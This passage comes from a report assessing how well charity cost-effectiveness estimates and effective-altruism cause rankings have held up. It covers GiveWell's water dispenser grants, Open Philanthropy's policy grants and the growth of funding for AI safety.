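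The surveys had overstated use. A separate study in Kenya found much lower use, and Evidence Action confirmed the problem there with a second survey. In September 2025, GiveWell's *Lookback* on the grant lowered the estimate from 7 to 5 times the benchmark, on the rough assumption that use in Malawi and Uganda was 25% lower than previously thought. GiveWell also paid independent researchers just over $900,000 to measure actual use in those two countries. They found that only about a third as many people used the dispensers as Evidence Action's data had suggested. GiveWell then estimated that renewing the grant there would be only twice as cost-effective as the benchmark, and decided not to renew it.

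Evidence Action's own staff collected the data. They judged by eye whether a water sample matched a colour on a wheel, and they seem to have interviewed too many of the keenest users. Five or six such biases together roughly tripled the apparent number of users, though GiveWell doesn't suspect fraud.

The September review had included ranges for some of the uncertainty. The grant could be 4 to 6 times as cost-effective as the benchmark, depending on how many deaths chlorine prevented. But the biggest error was in the number of users, which that range held fixed. GiveWell's chief executive, Elie Hassenfeld, says results usually match expectations when a grant comes up for renewal. This is reassuring only where someone other than the grantee has checked the results, which GiveWell now arranges for all its recent water grants.

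### Do good forecasts make a good estimate?

Coefficient Giving has tested a different part of its estimates, the predictions its staff record about what will happen after each grant, such as whether a trial will succeed. In a review of about 1,000 of these predictions, events that staff had given about a 40% chance happened about 35% of the time. Hickman describes the staff as fairly well calibrated, meaning that events happen about as often as they predict, though slightly optimistic.

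This is good evidence about one input, the chance of success. Using 35% instead of 40% for the tuberculosis trial would lower its estimated return from about 3,000 to about 2,600, still well above the bar. Most estimates of charities' impact would be very accurate if their other inputs were this close.

But the value of a grant also depends on how much good success would do and whether it would have happened anyway, and a successful trial reveals neither. For the lead paint scanner, staff could predict whether the new test would pass validation and later check. They will never observe how many years sooner the test arrived because of the grant, though the estimated return depends just as heavily on that. The estimate for the dispensers had a similar weakness. Forecasts of the number of dispensers (53,000) and of Evidence Action's survey results could both have been accurate, but the programme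 still reached far fewer people than GiveWell believed.

Calibration also doesn't show that staff can tell good grants from bad ones. If 40% of projects succeed, someone who gives every project a 40% chance is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone choose between projects. Hickman gives a result for only one level of probability, so outsiders can't judge how well the staff distinguish likely successes from unlikely ones.

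### Do different estimators agree?

When nobody can observe the total good a grant did, people can still compare different assessors' estimates of it. For intestinal worms, GiveWell's version of the corrected spreadsheet gave $138 per DALY once it counted long-term effects. Jonah Sinick, a volunteer, separately estimated about $83, mostly because he put the cost of treating a child at 8.5 cents and the spreadsheet put it at 22.5 cents. An earlier study's estimate was $280 per DALY. All three are within a factor of four, and even the lowest is about 24 times the published $3.41. A comparison like this could have exposed the original error years earlier.

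The Happier Lives Institute, which studies cost-effective ways to make people happier, has reviewed several of GiveWell's models. Its *A dozen doubts about GiveWell's numbers* proposes changes to the estimate for malaria nets, and making most of them at once lowers the estimated benefits by 29%. That is small compared with GiveWell's own revisions, but the institute adjusted GiveWell's model instead of building a separate one, so the two estimates share most of their inputs.

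Replicating a model can still reveal an assumption that readers would otherwise miss. GiveWell assumed that deworming a child raises their income for 40 years without the effect fading. Happier Lives Institute's *Deworming and decay* argues that this conflicts with data from the main study GiveWell relied on, and asks GiveWell to explain the assumption publicly.

Assessors disagree more when an estimate depends mostly on judgment, which helps explain the threefold gap between GiveWell's and Coefficient Giving's estimates for Coefficient Giving's grants. But assessors can also agree because they share a mistake. Many global health estimates rely on modelled estimates of deaths from each disease, and GiveWell has seen surprising changes between editions of one widely used model. GiveWell recently considered a programme in an area where modelled deaths from vaccine-preventable diseases were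 high, even though good recent evidence showed that most children there had been vaccinated. It decided that the modelled deaths were probably too high and turned the programme down. Two assessors who relied on the model would have agreed with each other and overestimated the benefits.

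## How well have the causes chosen by the three criteria held up?

GiveWell can find out within a few years whether a programme reached as many children as expected. A choice of cause takes longer to judge, but some of the early choices are now more than ten years old. 80,000 Hours published its first ranking in January 2014, and Open Philanthropy rated 24 causes about a year later. Both were in effect predictions about where extra money or work would do an unusual amount of good.

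### The rankings of 2014 and 2016

80,000 Hours called its 2014 ranking "just informed guesses" and expected it to change significantly. The table compares that ranking with the nine entries on the organisation's January 2026 list, which Small Wars Journal (2026) reprinted.

| Causes in the order of January 2014 | Place in January 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1. Prioritisation research | Removed in 2025 |
| 2. Promoting effective altruism | Removed in 2025 |
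| 3. Global catastrophic risks | Split up: AI risks 1st and 2nd, pandemics 3rd, great power conflict 5th |
| 4. Research policy and infrastructure | Not listed |
| 5. Ending factory farming | 6th |
| 6. Global health | 8th |
| 7. Improving decision-making | Not listed |
| 8. Immigration reform | Not listed |
| 9. Geoengineering research | Not listed, but climate change is 9th |
| 10. Biomedical research | Not listed |
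| 11. Economic empowerment in poor countries | Not listed |

In 2014, AI was one of several examples under global catastrophic risks, but by 2016 it had its own entry at the top of a list of ten. According to Effective Altruism Concepts, health in developing countries came last and was scored as less than a thousandth as promising as AI. 80,000 Hours fully recommended only three of the ten areas: AI, promoting effective altruism and prioritisation research.

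AI has stayed at the top ever since, but that is weak evidence that it belongs there, because the same organisation made every list and updates the old one instead of starting again. Others reached different answers at the time. In *Best problems to work on?*, the researcher Anders Sandberg ranked AI third among existential risks, behind nuclear war and biotechnology, though he thought it might still be the top priority for a specialised group such as Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

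80,000 Hours tested the 2014 ranking by changing one assumption at a time, such as how much future people matter or how far to trust common sense. Promoting effective altruism stayed in the top two on all seven resulting lists, which gave the organisation more confidence in its method. But promoting effective altruism would do well under almost any assumptions, because it brings more people to whichever cause is best.

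Some of the reasoning behind the early rankings is easier to check than the order of the causes. In 2014, 80,000 Hours gave factory farming 4 out of 5 for tractability, partly because of evidence that campaigns for vegetarianism reduced the number of farmed animals very cheaply. In *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, 80,000 Hours co-founder Benjamin Todd now says that persuading people to give up meat doesn't appear to work. The share of vegetarians and vegans has hardly changed in 20 years. But campaigns to persuade companies to stop using eggs from caged hens have been very successful, so the high tractability score looks right, though one of the main reasons for it was wrong. This supports the view that a cause can remain a good choice after people change their minds about how to work on it.

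80,000 Hours also wrote about catastrophic pandemics in 2014, six years before COVID-19, which Todd says most likely killed over 20 million people. The pandemic supports the high score for importance, but it is much weaker evidence about tractability, since Todd finds it unclear whether the world is any better prepared for the next one.

The forecasts about AI have held up well so far. In 2017, Robert Wiblin cited a survey of 29 leading computer scientists. More than half thought there was a better than even chance that by 2050 AI would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Since 2020, according to Todd, the median forecast for AGI on the website Metaculus has fallen from 50 years away to five. 80,000 Hours was right to take the technology seriously before most people did. But AI could become as powerful as 80,000 Hours expected without causing a catastrophe,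 and nobody knows how much the early safety work has reduced the risk.

### The 2019 comparison

Open Philanthropy came closest to testing the criteria. Coefficient Giving's *GiveWell's Top Charities Are (Increasingly) Hard to Beat*, written by Alexander Berger in July 2019, compares Open Philanthropy's grants for American policy and scientific research with GiveWell's top charities. Open Philanthropy had chosen the policy causes largely by importance, tractability and neglectedness.

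Berger compared each grant with giving the same money to an average American. The average American income was about $34,000 a year, while GiveDirectly's recipients lived on about $290. After overheads, $34,000 could double the income of one average American for a year, or of about 106 recipients. Cash transfers therefore counted as roughly 100 times as cost-effective as giving to an average American, and this was the original funding bar. By 2019, GiveWell thought that its best charities with funding gaps were 5 to 15 times as cost-effective as cash, so the bar rose to about 1,000 times.

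Since 2015 Open Philanthropy had made about 300 grants, worth almost $200 million, for criminal justice, immigration, housing, macroeconomic policy and science. Berger looked through the largest and found 33, worth $73 million, for which staff had estimated the returns before making the grant. All 33 had estimated returns of at least 100, but only eight, worth about $32 million, had estimates of 1,000 or more.

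More than half of that $32 million went to one project, Target Malaria, which develops genetically modified mosquitoes to fight the disease. It is a scientific project that would mostly help people in poor countries, so its high score doesn't support the choice of American policy causes. Without it, at most about 28% of the money in the sample went to grants that met the higher standard.

The average weighted by grant size looks better, at slightly above 1,000, because a few very high estimates made up for many lower ones. The average is arguably the fairer measure, since Open Philanthropy was deliberately looking for occasional huge successes. Berger pointed out that the whole portfolio would come out ahead if one or two of the large science grants turned out ten times as cost-effective as GiveWell's charities.

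But Berger thought the estimates behind this average were probably too high. The staff who made them usually already wanted to recommend the grant, and often left out diminishing returns and the chance that the research behind a policy was wrong. If the estimates were twice as high as they should have been, the true average was only a little over 500. GiveWell's estimates for its charities can also be badly wrong, but its staff had put far more work into them.

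Berger concluded that grants for American policy and science seldom beat GiveWell's top charities. He still expected that advocacy and research could beat those charities, especially if the work helped the world's poorest people. Open Philanthropy planned no rapid changes and hired researchers to look for better causes. It also valued the existing grants as an experiment, because they taught staff about different kinds of giving and produced results that were easier to observe than those of work on the distant future.

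These results compare one set of predictions with another. The estimates predate the grants, so they can't show how much good the money did. Staff also made estimates for only some of the grants, and those weren't a random sample.

### Criminal justice reform leaves

Open Philanthropy continued to fund criminal justice reform for more than two years after the comparison. Karnofsky still counted it among the funder's major focus areas in *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020*. The programme became an independent organisation, Just Impact, in November 2021, after making hundreds of grants totalling more than $130 million over six years.

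Robinson and Berger (2021), in *Our Criminal Justice Reform Program Is Now an Independent Organization*, gave the 2019 comparison as a reason for making the programme independent. GiveWell's charities could use large amounts of money more cost-effectively than many programmes for citizens of rich countries, so Open Philanthropy wanted to shift its future giving towards work such as distributing bed nets and reducing air pollution in South Asia. It also thought that independence would help the new organisation, Just Impact, attract other donors. Open Philanthropy imagined that, in the long run, it might regularly start programmes and let the mature ones become independent.

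Open Philanthropy continued funding at a lower level, giving Just Impact $52 million over three and a half years. That is about $15 million a year, roughly a third less than the average of about $22 million a year it had spent before.

Inside Philanthropy's *CZI’s Justice Reform Spinoff Has Ambitious Goals* describes the change as the closure of a successful programme. Robinson and Berger also thought the programme had gone well. They believed it had influenced the field's priorities, attracted other major donors and contributed to some notable reforms, but they didn't estimate how many years of imprisonment it had prevented. If they are right, Open Philanthropy's original judgment of the cause was fairly accurate: there was a real opportunity to make progress, but the cause was still only moderately important.

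### Did the criteria fail, or did the standard rise?

The standard rose. In 2015 GiveWell recommended three charities besides GiveDirectly, and together they could use about $145 million more in the short term. Open Philanthropy expected to give away billions and feared that these opportunities would run out, so it set the lower standard. By the end of 2018 GiveWell had seven such charities, which together could use $290 million more. All 33 grants in the comparison met the standard that applied when Open Philanthropy chose the causes.

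But the higher standard doesn't fully excuse the choice. In 2015, GiveWell thought its three charities were 5 to 10 times as cost-effective as cash. As long as those charities needed money, a grant that only just beat cash was a worse use of it. Open Philanthropy could have seen this from GiveWell's estimates, but not from a table that compared American causes mostly with one another, because a rating of "moderate" for criminal justice reform doesn't show how it compares with bed nets.

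The choice of country mattered more than the choice between American causes. To score 1,000, a policy has to produce $1,000 in income for every dollar spent promoting it if it benefits Americans, but only $10 if it benefits people a hundred times poorer. Open Philanthropy had started with American policy because it could understand and judge it better, not because it valued Americans more. The three criteria then helped it choose from a list that already left out many of the most promising options.

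The conclusion also depends on moral weights. Berger noted that many people think an extra dollar is worth only somewhat more to a poor person than to a rich one, or that donors have stronger duties to their fellow citizens. On either view, the American grants would look better. Open Philanthropy was sceptical about special duties to fellow citizens, but thought it should perhaps give such views some weight.

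So the comparison is evidence against using the criteria on a narrow list without checking the winners against an option outside the list. It is weaker evidence against the criteria themselves, because someone who had applied them to the whole world, and measured importance by the benefit to people's lives, might have avoided the problem.

### What happened to other early choices?

Open Philanthropy's other 2015 ratings had mixed results as predictions. The table follows criminal justice reform and four other causes.

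| Cause | Importance | Tractability | Crowdedness | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice reform | Moderate | Unusual window of opportunity | Moderate | Became independent in 2021 |
| Farm animals | Depends on values | Highly uncertain | Low | Companies agreed to stop using caged hens |
| Housing | Moderate | Highly uncertain | Very low | Campaigners won major reforms |
| Lead in soil | Moderate | Highly uncertain | Very low | A much broader lead fund opened in 2024 |
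| Climate change | High | Highly uncertain | High | Open Philanthropy did not prioritise it |

The tractability ratings would have been a poor guide to outcomes. Work on farm animals and housing achieved a lot despite its uncertain prospects, while the funder dropped the cause with the clearest opportunity. Neglectedness was a better guide. But five causes are too few to establish a pattern, and outcomes are easier to find for causes that succeeded.

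Lead shows how much a cause's rating can depend on how the cause is defined. The 2015 entry covered research on contaminated soil and American policy, and Open Philanthropy considered it only moderately important. Its later fund also deals with paint, spices and other sources in poor countries, where the harm is far greater. The 2015 rating may have been right for the cause as defined then, but it would have misled anyone who took it as a judgment on lead poisoning in general.

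### AI safety is no longer tiny

Neglectedness scores can go out of date faster than scores on the other two criteria. In April 2016, 80,000 Hours' *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer* put funding for research on the risks of superintelligent machines at "well under $10 million a year". The table shows how the field has grown. The scores for every year except 2017 are interpolations from 80,000 Hours' old table.

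| Year | Annual money | Full-time workers | Neglectedness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $3 million | – | 9.0 |
| 2017 | $9 million | Fewer than 100 | 8 |
| 2020 | $50 million | – | 6.6 |
| 2025 | $351 million from Coefficient Giving alone | About 1,100 | 4.9 |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion expected from Coefficient Giving alone | – | 4 or less |

The figures for 2015 and 2017 come from Wiblin, and the one for 2020 comes from *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, a later 80,000 Hours profile. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* gives the number of workers in 2025, about 600 of them technical. One reader thought this analysis left out dozens of organisations.

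The spending figures are not strictly comparable. Coefficient Giving's totals cover more than research, and they are commitments, some of which organisations may spend over several years. Longterm Wiki's *Safety Research & Resources*, in a machine-written summary from January 2026, puts total funding at $150–400 million a year. This source is weak, and Coefficient Giving's 2025 commitments were near the top of that range. But even $150 million would be about 17 times the 2017 figure.

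A fall from 8 points to 4 means that an extra dollar does a hundredth as much good, if nothing else has changed. In 2016, AI's lead over health in poor countries was more than six points. Subtracting four points would leave a lead of just over two, which 80,000 Hours considered a close call. This result is approximate because 80,000 Hours rewrote its scoring method in early 2017.

Nobody should update the neglectedness score alone, however. Wiblin's profile gave AI 15 points for scale, based on a 1–10% risk of a serious catastrophe within a century. It gave 4 for solvability, because 80,000 Hours thought that doubling the effort would reduce the risk by about 1%. *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* later put the risk of an existential catastrophe at around 10%, which corresponds to 16 points for scale. Coefficient Giving also thinks that experimental safety research has become more tractable.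 Suppose that another doubling would now reduce the risk by about 3%:

| | 2017 | Only neglectedness updated | All three updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | 15 | 15 | 16 |
| Neglectedness | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Solvability | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 27 | 23 | 25 |
| Good done by an extra dollar, relative to 2017 | 1 | 1/100 | 1/10 |

With all three factors updated, AI would still score more than four points above health in poor countries, a clear lead. The case for AI has therefore weakened at the margin, but it still holds. AI would keep its full score of 27 only if doubling spending from $1 billion to $2 billion removed about a third of the risk, which seems very optimistic. Its score could fall much less if returns diminish more slowly than the scoring system assumes, as Open Philanthropy thought they did for GiveWell's grants.

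The value of an extra worker has probably fallen less than the value of an extra dollar, because the number of workers grew about elevenfold between 2017 and 2025, while the money grew at least 39-fold. The field's neglectedness score for 2025 would be 5.9 instead of 4.9 if it were based only on the number of workers. Someone choosing a career may care more about the higher score, because it reflects the shortage of people.

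Small fields are especially prone to such changes. Another $1 billion a year would hardly affect the score for global health, but the same amount has transformed AI safety. Todd suggests looking for problems that resemble AI safety in 2015, such as how people should treat digital minds, which only a handful of people study. Anyone who follows this advice will need to check the figures often, because successful advocates draw more people and money to a neglected problem.

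The 2017 scores also included a prediction that nobody can check, because the predicted effect is far too small to detect among other changes in the estimated risk. Annual spending on AI safety doubled more than five times between 2017 and 2025. If each doubling reduced the risk by 1%, the total reduction would be about 5% of the risk, so a 10% chance of catastrophe would become 9.5%. Over the same period, 80,000 Hours raised its estimate of the risk, mostly for reasons unrelated to how well safety researchers did their work.

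### What would a better test look like?

Almost everyone who judged these causes had a stake in the answer. 80,000 Hours was working on the two causes it ranked highest in 2014, Open Philanthropy's staff estimated the returns on their own grants, and Todd helped to found the organisation whose record he describes. Their judgements may still be right, and Berger published a comparison that was unflattering to his own grants. But an assessment by a researcher with nothing to gain from either result would be more convincing.

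The assessors also influenced one another. For its 2014 list, 80,000 Hours gathered causes from sources including GiveWell and the Copenhagen Consensus, applied the criteria intuitively, and discussed the results at length with colleagues. It would be better to give several people the same evidence and have them score each cause without seeing anyone else's scores. Agreement would then be stronger evidence for a ranking than it is now, and wide disagreement would show that the ranking depended heavily on who made it.

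The biggest gap in the evidence is what happened to the causes that funders rejected. Open Philanthropy listed 14 of its 24 causes as not currently prioritised, including climate change, tax policy and paid sick leave. If those causes offered grants as good as the ones it made, the criteria did not help it choose. To find out, researchers would have to identify what a funder could have paid for in 2015, then look at what similar projects achieved with money from other sources.

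Assessors can no longer score the 2015 causes blind, because they would already know which campaigns succeeded. A funder could instead record scores for the causes it is considering now, before choosing among them, and pay someone independent to follow both the causes it funds and those it rejects. The first useful results might take ten years.
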